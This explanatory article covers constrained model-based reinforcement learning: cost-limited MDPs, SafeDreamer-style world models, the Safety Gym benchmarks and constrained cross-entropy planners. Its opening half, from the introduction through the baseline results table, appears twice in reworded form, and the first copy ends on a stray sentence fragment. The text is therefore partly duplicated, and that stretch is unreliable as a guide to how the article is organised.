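# Constrained planning with learned safety costs in model-based reinforcement learning

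## What does it mean to plan under a safety cost?

Constrained planning with learned safety costs is a group of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict how well a course of action will do at a task and, separately, how much harm it will cause. It then looks for a course of action that does well at the task while keeping the predicted harm under a limit a person chose. Most experiments use simulated robots that must reach a place or move an object without hitting anything.

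Researchers call the program the agent. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is high when the task is going well. It picks actions by a rule called its policy, usually written π, which may involve chance, giving each possible action a probability. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards, rather than just the next reward. Later rewards usually count for less. If the discount factor is γ, a number just below 1, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as one now.

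### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a task, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a second number at each step, the cost, and a limit on how much of it the agent may run up. With reward r, cost c and cost limit b, the problem reads:

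$$\max_{\pi}\; J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b,$$

$$J^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J^C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. The constraint rules out any policy whose expected cost exceeds b, however much reward it earns, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that remain. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states the problem for any number of costs, each with its own limit, and a policy must meet all of the limits.

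A safety cost measures harm separately from reward. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong and train the agent in the ordinary way. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) objects that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. A penalty that is too small produces a reckless agent, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. The paper adds that even a penalty that is right for the finished policy does not keep the agent safe while it is still learning.

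An example from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the same work, illustrates the first objection. A car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a trip pays 10, that careful driving completes 8 trips a day without a collision, and that reckless driving completes 12 trips with 3 collisions. Careful driving earns 80. At a fine of 10, reckless driving earns 120 − 30 = 90, so the agent learns to drive recklessly. Careful driving earns more only if the fine is above 13.33, and to calculate that figure the designer would have to know beforehand how many trips and collisions each kind of driving would produce. In the constrained version, the designer chooses the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

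Another difference is that more reward is always better, whereas safety requirements are generally met once the cost is low enough. The cost limit marks that point, and Ray and colleagues hold that pushing the cost below it makes the system no safer in any useful sense. They also conjecture that costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards. For example, a cost for striking a person applies when assembling any product, but a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another.

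Critics reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and may write it badly. On this view, constrained learning only moves the alignment problem (getting an agent to behave as its user intends) from one function to another. Ray and colleagues answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human judgments can also learn costs, so the two lines of work complement each other. That seems right, but the main criticism still holds, because a CMDP constrains only what the cost function measures. If scratching the floor has zero cost, the best policy may have the robot scratch it repeatedly.

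### What an average permits

The constraint applies to the expected cost, which doesn't show how much the cost varies between episodes. A policy that incurs an undiscounted cost of 0 in nine of every ten episodes and 20 in the other has an average cost of 2, so it satisfies a cost limit of 2. A second policy that incurs exactly 2 in every episode also satisfies the limit. A third that incurs 3 in every episode violates it, even though its worst episode is far milder than the first policy's.

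Whether the first policy is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. If 20 means twenty steps spent brushing against a cardboard box, the policy may be acceptable. If it means a person pinned against a wall for twenty steps, the policy is unacceptable even though the other nine episodes are clean. A limit of 2 on the cost of every episode would reject this policy and keep the second. Ray and colleagues mention some constraints from earlier work that lie between these two kinds of limit. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a given level. Allowing a cost of 10 or more in at most 5% of episodes would exclude the first policy, which reaches that level in 10% of them. A constraint on the conditional value at risk caps the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes. Over the worst tenth, that average is 20 for the first policy and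 2 for the second. One can also bound the expected cost in each state separately.

Most published work nonetheless uses the average cost. When a paper reports that an agent satisfied its constraint, this normally means that the mean cost over episodes stayed within the limit, which doesn't show how bad the worst episodes were.

### World models

Using the CMDP formula requires working out what a policy will lead to. This can be calculated in a simple enough environment, but a robot with a camera must either try actions and observe the results or learn to predict them. A world model is a learned predictor of these results. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that computes an internal state from the history of observations and actions, then uses that state and a proposed action to predict the next internal state, the next observation, the reward,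 the safety cost and events such as the end of the episode.

The best-known examples belong to the Dreamer family, and much of the research on learned costs builds on them. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same training settings. At each step, its world model works as follows.

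1. A sequence model updates a running memory, $h_t$, from the previous memory, the previous compressed observation and the previous action.
2. An encoder takes that memory and the new observation $x_t$, for instance a camera image, and compresses them into a short code, $z_t$. Together $h_t$ and $z_t$ make up the latent state.
3. A dynamics predictor guesses the code from the memory alone, without the observation. This is the part that lets the model run ahead of events.
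4. Small networks called heads read the latent state and predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. A decoder reconstructs the observation, which forces the latent state to hold on to what was in the image.

The model learns from stored experience, using a training objective with three parts. The first trains it to reconstruct observations and to predict rewards and whether the episode continues. The second pulls the dynamics predictor's output towards the code that the encoder produces from the real observation. The third, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the code towards that output so that codes become easier to predict. After training, the model can continue without the encoder for any proposed sequence of actions, using each predicted code as input to the next step.

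DreamerV3 has no notion of cost. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added one by giving the model a further head, the cost model, which predicts the cost of the current step from the latent state. They also added a cost critic, a network that estimates the total cost still to come. The agent then solves the CMDP inside its own model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J^R_\phi(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C_\phi(\pi) \le b.$$

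The only new symbol is the subscript φ, which stands for the parameters of the learned model. The constraint now limits the *predicted* cost, so if the model underestimates how often the robot will hit a pillar, a policy can satisfy this constraint and still violate the original one.

Newer models have not displaced this design. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on flying quadrotors, still presents DreamerV3 as the representative framework. DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, replaces the recurrent network with a large transformer, the architecture behind language models. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft purely from recorded data. Learning from recordings is attractive for safety because the agent has no accidents while it learns. However, a later revision of the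 survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists slower sampling as the larger model's drawback, which matters if a robot must simulate many futures before each move.

### Planning at the moment of choice, and practising beforehand

An agent can use a world model while it is acting or before it acts. In decision-time planning, the agent proposes several action sequences at every step, runs each through the model, and chooses the best by comparing their predicted rewards and costs. It usually executes only the first action of the chosen sequence and then plans again from the new state, a procedure called model predictive control (MPC). The agent therefore needs the model throughout deployment.

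An agent can also plan in advance by training on imagined experience, as DreamerV3 does. Starting from states it has actually visited, the agent imagines short trajectories and uses them to train a critic, which estimates the expected return from a latent state, and an actor, which is the policy. When the agent acts in the environment, it takes the action the actor proposes without looking ahead. Huang and colleagues call this background planning, and they call looking ahead while acting online planning. They built versions of SafeDreamer for both because online planning takes too long for some real-time settings.

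Planners and trained actors each have a weakness that the other partly avoids. A planner with a short horizon cannot account for dangers beyond it. A trained actor responds quickly, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can retain biases from the imagined experience it learned from, even when the model is no longer in use. That imagined experience also covers only a short horizon. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps at a time with a discount factor of 0.997. If rewards arrived evenly forever, those steps would carry less than 5% of the total weight in the return, and the rest would come from the critic's estimate. The same would be true of a cost critic with the same horizon and discount, so the agent's ability to foresee harm would depend heavily on the quality of that critic's estimate.

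### Safety Gym and its successor

To compare methods, researchers needed common tasks with a built-in cost, so Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019. In its simulated environments, one of three robots has to get through a cluttered space. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, so even going straight takes coordination. Doggo has four legs with three controls each.

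In the Goal task the robot drives to a marked spot, and a new spot appears elsewhere when it arrives. In Button it must press whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push it must push a box into a target area. The clutter includes hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter, as well as fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. In Button, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. Because hazards have no physical substance, only the cost discourages the robot from driving through them, which is often the quickest way to the goal.

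Each combination of robot and task has one level with no dangers, for debugging, and two levels with increasing numbers of them. The levels with dangers provide 18 environments with constraints. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode so that an agent cannot memorise a safe route. By default the cost at a step is 1 if anything unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, so a light touch and a hard crash count the same.

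In the 2019 experiments, each episode lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, which later work has largely kept. Unlike the formula given earlier, these experiments summed costs without discounting, so the limit allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps on average. This is not a strict standard, since an agent that spent one entire episode inside a hazard would still meet it if it had no unsafe contact in 39 others.

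Ray and colleagues recommended three measures:

- The *reward return* is the total reward of an episode, averaged over episodes.
- The *cost return* is the total cost of an episode, averaged in the same way, and it is the quantity that the cost limit constrains.
- The *cost rate* is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode was just within the limit.

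The cost rate counts accidents during training, which the other two measures miss if they are read only at the end. Its proposers acknowledge that a run that swings between very safe and very dangerous episodes can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a long run can dilute a bad start. Many later comparisons left the cost rate out. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes much of the benchmark work as considering only the return and cost of the final policy.

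Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues published in 2023, took over the tasks and replaced their ageing software, whose link to the physics simulator had not been updated since 2021. It added two robots, a racing car and a four-legged "ant", along with new tasks, several of which limit a robot's speed. It also added multi-agent environments and more realistic tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. These image-based tasks suit world models well, because a compressed state is most useful when the raw observation is an image.

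### The first baselines

The 2019 paper also tested five existing algorithms, none of which used a world model. Two of them, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), ignored cost. Two others were PPO and TRPO with a Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on cost that rises and falls during training, like the fine in OpenAI's example. The fifth was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and others had introduced in 2017. At each update, CPO calculates how far it can change the policy without breaking the constraint. The averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1, were as follows.

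| Algorithm | Reward return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO was designed to respect constraints throughout training, but it had 59% of PPO's excess cost, while the simpler Lagrangian methods came close to the limit. This contradicted the 2017 paper, which shared an author with the new one. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's result to approximation errors in its updates that showed up only in harder environments. CPO's higher return did not help it in their ranking, which places any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it.

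The Lagrangian methods, however, lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward, and nearly all of it with Doggo. There, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty had a scaled return of 0.00, and TRPO with the same penalty had 0.05. Both stayed close to the cost limit because they had hardly learned to do the task, which is why a low cost return means little without the reward.

I would not lean too hard on the ranking either.

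## What does it mean to plan under a safety cost?

Constrained planning with learned safety costs is a group of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict how well a course of action will do at a task and, separately, how much harm it will cause. It then looks for behaviour that does well at the task while keeping the predicted harm under a limit a person has chosen. Most experiments use simulated robots that must reach a place or move an object without hitting anything.

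At each time step the program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which is high when the task is going well. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, usually written π, which may assign a probability to each possible action. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as one now.

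### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a task, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a second number at each step, the cost, and a limit on how much of it the agent may run up. With reward r, cost c and cost limit b, the problem reads:

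$$\max_{\pi}\; J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b,$$

$$J^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J^C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over the randomness in the environment and in the policy. A policy whose expected cost exceeds b is ruled out, however much reward it earns, and the goal is to find the remaining policy that earns the most reward on average. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states the problem for any number of costs, each with its own limit, and a policy must satisfy all the limits.

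Keeping the safety cost separate from the reward spares the designer from choosing how much reward to subtract when something goes wrong. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a designer cannot work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. A penalty that is too small produces a reckless agent, and one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing. They added that even a penalty that is right for the finished policy does not ensure safety while the agent is still learning.

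OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the same work, illustrates the difficulty of choosing a penalty with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trip pays 10, careful driving completes 8 trips a day without a collision, and reckless driving completes 12 trips with 3 collisions. Careful driving earns 80. At a fine of 10, reckless driving earns 120 − 30 = 90, so the agent learns to be reckless. Careful driving earns more only if the fine is above 13.33, and the designer can't calculate that figure without knowing in advance how many trips and collisions each kind of driving produces. In the constrained version, the designer chooses the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

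Reward and safety also differ in that more reward is always better, whereas a safety requirement can generally be fully met. The cost limit marks the point at which the requirement is met, and Ray and colleagues hold that reducing the cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. They also conjecture that costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both tasks.

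Critics reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and may write it badly. On this view, constrained learning only moves the alignment problem (getting an agent to behave as its user intends) from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human judgments can also learn costs, so the two lines of work complement each other. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve the main criticism, because a CMDP constrains only what the cost function penalizes. If scratching the floor has zero cost, the best policy may still have the robot scratch it repeatedly.

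### What an average permits

The constraint applies to expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still far exceed the limit in some episodes. Suppose the limit is 2 and there is no discounting. An erratic policy that incurs a cost of 0 in nine of every ten episodes and 20 in the tenth averages 2, so it satisfies the constraint, as does a steady policy that incurs exactly 2 in every episode. A policy that incurs 3 in every episode violates the constraint, even though its worst episode has a much lower cost than the erratic policy's.

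Whether the erratic policy is acceptable depends on what the cost measures. Twenty steps spent brushing against a cardboard box may be acceptable, but twenty steps spent pinning a person against a wall are not, even if the other nine episodes are free of contact. A limit of 2 on every episode would reject the erratic policy and keep the steady one. Ray and colleagues mention other constraints from earlier work that can distinguish the two policies. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a given level. For example, allowing a cost of 10 or more in at most 5% of episodes would exclude the erratic policy, which reaches that level in 10% of them. A constraint on the conditional value at risk caps the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. Over the worst tenth, that average is 20 for the erratic policy and 2 for the steady one. One can also bound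 the expected cost in each state separately.

The usual choice is still to constrain the average safety cost. When a paper reports that an agent satisfied its constraint, it normally means that the mean cost over episodes stayed within the limit, which doesn't show how bad the worst episodes were.

### World models

Using the CMDP formula requires working out what a policy will lead to. In a simple enough environment, one could calculate this. A robot with a camera can't, so it must either try actions and observe the results or learn to predict them. A world model is a learned predictor. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that computes an internal state from the history of observations and actions, then uses that state and a proposed action to predict the next internal state, the next observation, the reward, the safety cost and events such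 as the end of the episode.

The best-known examples belong to the Dreamer family, and much of the research on learned costs builds on them. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same training settings. Its world model works as follows at each step.

1. A sequence model updates a running memory, $h_t$, from the previous memory, the previous compressed observation and the previous action.
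2. An encoder takes that memory and the new observation $x_t$, for instance a camera image, and compresses them into a short code, $z_t$. Together $h_t$ and $z_t$ make up the latent state.
3. A dynamics predictor guesses the code from the memory alone, without the observation. This is the part that lets the model run ahead of events.
4. Small networks called heads read the latent state and predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. A decoder reconstructs the observation, which forces the latent state to keep what was in the image.

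The model is trained on stored experience. One part of the training objective penalises errors in the reconstructions, rewards and continuation predictions. A second part pulls the dynamics predictor's output towards the code that the encoder produced from the real observation. A third, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the code towards the prediction so that codes become easier to predict. After training, the model can stop using the encoder and continue from its own predictions, one step at a time, for any proposed sequence of actions.

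DreamerV3 does not predict cost. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, gave the model a further head, the cost model, which predicts the cost of the current step from the latent state. They also added a cost critic, a network that estimates the total cost still to come. The agent then solves the CMDP inside its own model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J^R_\phi(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C_\phi(\pi) \le b.$$

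The only new symbol is the subscript φ, which stands for the parameters of the learned model. The constraint now limits the cost that the model *predicts*. If the model underestimates how often the robot will hit a pillar, a policy can satisfy this constraint and still violate the original one.

DreamerV3 is still a common reference point. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on flying quadrotors, presents it as the representative framework. Its successor, Dreamer 4, uses a large transformer, the architecture behind language models. According to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone. Learning from recordings is attractive for safety because the agent causes no accidents while it learns. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists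 slower sampling as the larger model's drawback, which matters if a robot must imagine many futures before each move.

### Planning at the moment of choice, and practising beforehand

An agent can use a world model before it acts or while it is acting. In decision-time planning, the agent proposes several action sequences at every step, uses the model to predict the rewards and costs of each, and chooses the best. Usually it executes only the first action of the chosen sequence and then plans again from the new state, a procedure called model predictive control (MPC). The agent therefore needs the model throughout deployment.

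An agent can also plan in advance by training on imagined experience. DreamerV3 imagines short trajectories from states it has actually visited and uses them to train two more networks: a critic, which estimates the expected return from a latent state, and an actor, which is the policy. When the agent acts in the environment, it takes the action the actor proposes without looking ahead. Huang and colleagues call this background planning, as opposed to online planning, where the agent looks ahead each time it acts. They built versions of SafeDreamer for both because online planning is too slow for some real-time settings.

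A planner with a short horizon cannot account for dangers beyond it. A trained actor responds quickly, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can retain biases from the imagined experience it learned from, even when the model is no longer in use. The imagined rollouts are also short. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps at a time with a discount factor of 0.997. If rewards arrived evenly forever, those 16 steps would make up less than 5% of the discounted return, and the rest would depend on the critic's estimate. An agent that used a cost critic with the same horizon and discount would depend just as heavily on that critic's estimate to foresee harm.

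### Safety Gym and its successor

Researchers needed common tasks with a built-in safety cost to compare methods, so Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019. In its simulated environments, a robot has to get through a cluttered space. There are three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, so even going straight takes coordination. Doggo has four legs with three controls each.

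In the Goal task, the robot drives to a marked spot, and a new spot appears elsewhere when it arrives. In Button, it must press whichever of several buttons is lit, and pressing the wrong one counts as unsafe. In Push, it must push a box into a target area. The clutter includes fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter. Hazards have no physical substance, so only the cost discourages the robot from driving through one, even when that is the quickest way to the goal.

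Each combination of robot and task has one level with no dangers, for debugging, and two levels with increasing numbers of dangers. The levels with dangers make up 18 constrained environments. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode so that an agent cannot memorise a safe route. By default, the cost at a step is 1 if anything unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, so a light touch and a hard crash have the same cost.

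The 2019 experiments used 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25, a limit that has since become customary. Unlike the formula given earlier, they summed costs without discounting, so a limit of 25 allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps on average. This is not a strict standard, because an agent would meet it exactly if it incurred no cost in 39 episodes and spent the whole of the fortieth inside a hazard.

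Ray and colleagues recommended three measures:

- The *reward return* is the total reward of an episode, averaged over episodes.
- The *cost return* is the total cost of an episode, averaged in the same way, and it is the quantity that the cost limit constrains.
- The *cost rate* is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode was just within the limit.

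The cost rate counts accidents during training, which the final policy's returns leave out. Many later comparisons still omitted it. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes much of the benchmark work as looking only at the return and cost of the final policy. The cost rate's proposers acknowledge that it can be the same for a steady run and one that swings between very safe and very dangerous episodes, and that high costs early in training can be averaged out over a long run.

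Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues published in 2023, took over the tasks and replaced the software underneath them, because the old link to the physics simulator had not been updated after 2021. It added two robots, a racing car and a four-legged "ant", and new tasks, some of which limit a robot's speed. It also added environments with more than one agent and more realistic scenes for agents that see only camera images. The camera tasks suit world models well because a compressed state is most useful when the raw observation is an image.

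### The first baselines

The 2019 paper also tested existing algorithms, none of which used a world model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) ignored cost. The paper ran both again with a Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on cost that rises and falls during training, like the fine in OpenAI's example. The last algorithm was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and others introduced in 2017. At every update, CPO calculates how far it can change the policy without breaking the constraint. The results below are averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

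| Algorithm | Reward return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO is designed to respect constraints throughout training, yet it had 59% of PPO's excess cost, while the simpler Lagrangian methods came close to the limit. This contradicted the 2017 paper, which shared an author with the new one. Ray and colleagues attributed the result to approximation errors in CPO, in environments that they inferred were harder than those in the earlier tests. They ranked any agent that broke the limit below every agent that kept it, so CPO's higher return did not make up for its excess cost.

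The Lagrangian methods, however, gave up roughly two thirds to three quarters of the reward to stay safe, and nearly all of it with Doggo. There, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty had a scaled return of 0.00 and TRPO with the same penalty had 0.05. Both kept close to the cost limit but had hardly learned the task, so a low cost return should be judged together with the reward.

The ranking calls for some caution. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand, ran each three times per environment and left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 version of CPO had used. When Ji and colleagues reran the methods in 2023, with new code and the same cost limit of 25, the ranking was less clear. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty had the worst cost return, 37.6, compared with 27.4 for CPO and 22.9 for TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty.

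Ray and colleagues also saw a difficulty in all these algorithms that more tuning would not remove. A method that learns only from fresh experience, with no memory of past episodes and no model, has to keep having accidents to keep learning about them. Their Point and Car agents trained for ten million steps, and an agent exactly at the cost limit throughout would have spent 250,000 of those steps doing something unsafe. Ray and colleagues therefore singled out methods with a memory or a learned model as particularly interesting for future work.

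## How does a planner keep predicted cost under a limit?

An agent with a learned model can find out that a plan is dangerous without carrying it out. Model predictive control replans before every action, starting from the state the agent actually reached, which limits the harm a wrong prediction can cause.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, pose the search for a plan as a small constrained problem:

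$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t), \quad c(s_{t+1})=0.$$

Here T is the planning horizon, the number of steps the plan covers. f is the learned model of how states change, and c is the cost model, which outputs 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one.

This version permits no predicted cost at any planned step. A planner can instead allow a plan some cost, but then it has to convert the limit for an episode into a limit for a plan. Huang and colleagues do this by multiplying a plan's average cost per step by the number of steps in the episode. One unsafe step in a ten-step plan then counts as 100 in a 1,000-step episode, so even one puts the plan over the customary limit of 25.

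### Searching by sampling

There is no formula for finding the best plan with learned networks, so planners usually guess many plans and improve on the best guesses. The standard procedure is the cross-entropy method. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) used it in PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer. At each step, PlaNet starts with a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero for every action in the plan. It draws many action sequences, runs each through the world model and adds up the predicted rewards. It then refits the mean and spread of each distribution to the sequences with the highest totals, known as the elites, and draws again from the refitted distributions.

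After a fixed number of rounds, PlaNet executes the mean of the first action. The search is fast because the model predicts rewards from latent states without generating images. When the next observation arrives, PlaNet restarts from the wide initial distributions so that it doesn't stay stuck near its old plan. A similar method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), also samples action sequences but gives the better ones more weight in the update.

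Neither procedure accounts for a safety cost. The simplest fix is to subtract a penalty from a plan's score for each unit of predicted cost, but then the designer again has to guess the right penalty.

### Ranking by cost, then by reward

*Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) removes the need for a penalty by changing how the cross-entropy method picks the k elites it keeps each round. If fewer than k candidates satisfy the cost limit, the elites are the k candidates with the lowest cost, whatever their reward. Otherwise, the elites are the k candidates with the highest reward among those that satisfy the limit.

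Here is one round with invented numbers. A robot has a hazard straight ahead, the limit on a plan's cost is 2, and the planner keeps two elites out of six candidates. For simplicity, each plan is a single steering angle that the robot holds throughout.

| Plan | Steering angle | Predicted reward | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 10 | 8 |
| B | 10° left | 9 | 6 |
| C | 15° right | 8 | 5 |
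| D | 25° left | 7 | 3 |
| E | 35° left | 5 | 1 |
| F | 40° right | 4 | 4 |

Only plan E is within the limit, so the planner ranks the plans by cost and keeps E and D, even though D exceeds the limit. The refitted distribution has a mean of 30° left and a standard deviation of 5°. The ordinary cross-entropy method would have kept A and B and centred the next round on 5° left, almost straight at the hazard. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of cost, the planner would also have kept A and B, because both would score 6, higher than the other plans. With a penalty of 2, it would have kept D and E.

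Suppose the next six angles lie between 22° and 38° left, and only the 22° plan exceeds the limit. The planner now has enough safe candidates, so it discards the 22° plan, even though it has the highest reward, and ranks the other five by reward. If the best two are at 27° and 29°, the new mean is 28°. The search moved away from the hazard until it found safe plans, then back towards higher reward as far as the limit allowed.

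In their own experiments, Wen and Topcu sampled policies instead of action sequences, and ran each policy, a small neural network, in simulation. They tested a robot navigation task with four combinations of objective and constraint, starting from a policy that broke the constraint. In all four, their method found a policy that satisfied the constraint. Constrained policy optimization, the algorithm that also did poorly on Safety Gym, either needed many more samples to find one or converged to a policy that still broke the constraint.

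Wen and Topcu also proved that their method converges under certain conditions, though possibly only to a local optimum. The proof allows the number of samples to grow from round to round. A planner that must choose an action within a second has a fixed number of samples and only a few rounds, so the proof gives little assurance that it will converge.

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to action sequences inside MPC, learning both the dynamics and the cost from data. Unsafe states are rare in such data, so a classifier that labels every state safe can still be right most of the time. They therefore stored safe and unsafe experience separately and capped the ratio between them in training. Their planner ranks candidates by cost only when it finds no safe ones, and it uses the worst prediction from several models as a margin for model error. SafeDreamer's online planner also uses Wen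 and Topcu's rule.

### What sampling can miss

A sampling planner can choose only among the plans it has sampled. If none is safe, the constraint can rank them but cannot produce a better one. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, points out that no finite number of samples guarantees a safe plan, and that the chance of sampling one falls as the safe region shrinks and as the plan gets longer.

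Safe plans can become much harder to sample as plans get longer. Suppose a random action is safe with probability 0.8 at each step, independently of the other steps. About 11% of ten-step plans are then safe throughout, so 512 samples contain about 55 safe plans. With 20 steps the expected number is about 6, and with 30 steps it is less than 1. Refitting helps because each round samples from a region where the previous round found lower costs, but the first rounds still depend on chance to find such a region.

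Penalties have the same weakness. *BC-MPPI* (2025) notes that violations remain possible whenever the sampler draws no good plan that satisfies the constraints. *C-Free-Uniform* (2025) similarly notes that obstacle penalties barely change the sampling distribution, so most samples are wasted in cluttered places. Both papers propose samplers that draw safe plans more often.

Averaging the elites can also produce an unsafe plan. If one elite passes a pillar on the left and another on the right, their mean may run straight into it. The samplers in Younger's experiments therefore check the averaged plan in the model and, if it fails, execute the best sampled plan instead.

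The constrained rule may find safe plans that don't complete the task. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a robot had to stay in a lane and avoid a disk that blocked the lane. The robot could not reach the goal without breaking one of these constraints, but it could satisfy both indefinitely by standing still. Under Wen and Topcu's rule, it broke neither constraint in any of 20 runs and never reached the goal.

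The same thing happened in a harder task where the robot had to push a T-shaped block. With exact predictions and a nearby goal, the rule worked well. The block ended up about 21 pixels from its target on average, and the robot broke each constraint in less than 1% of steps. With goals farther away, the error rose to 56 and then 88 pixels. With 300 samples per round instead of 1,200, the planner often failed to find any plan that completed the task, even at the original distance. When a learned world model replaced the exact predictions, the average error was 105 pixels, again with few violations.

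Roldan Sanchez and colleagues propose ranking the constraints as the remedy. Their planner, TierCEM, removes candidates that fail the most important constraint, then those that fail the next, and so on. If a constraint would remove every remaining candidate, the planner keeps those that break it least. When progress on the task ranked first, the obstacle second and the lane third, the final error in the learned model fell to 58 pixels. The robot was outside its lane in 66% of steps and touched the forbidden region in 10%.

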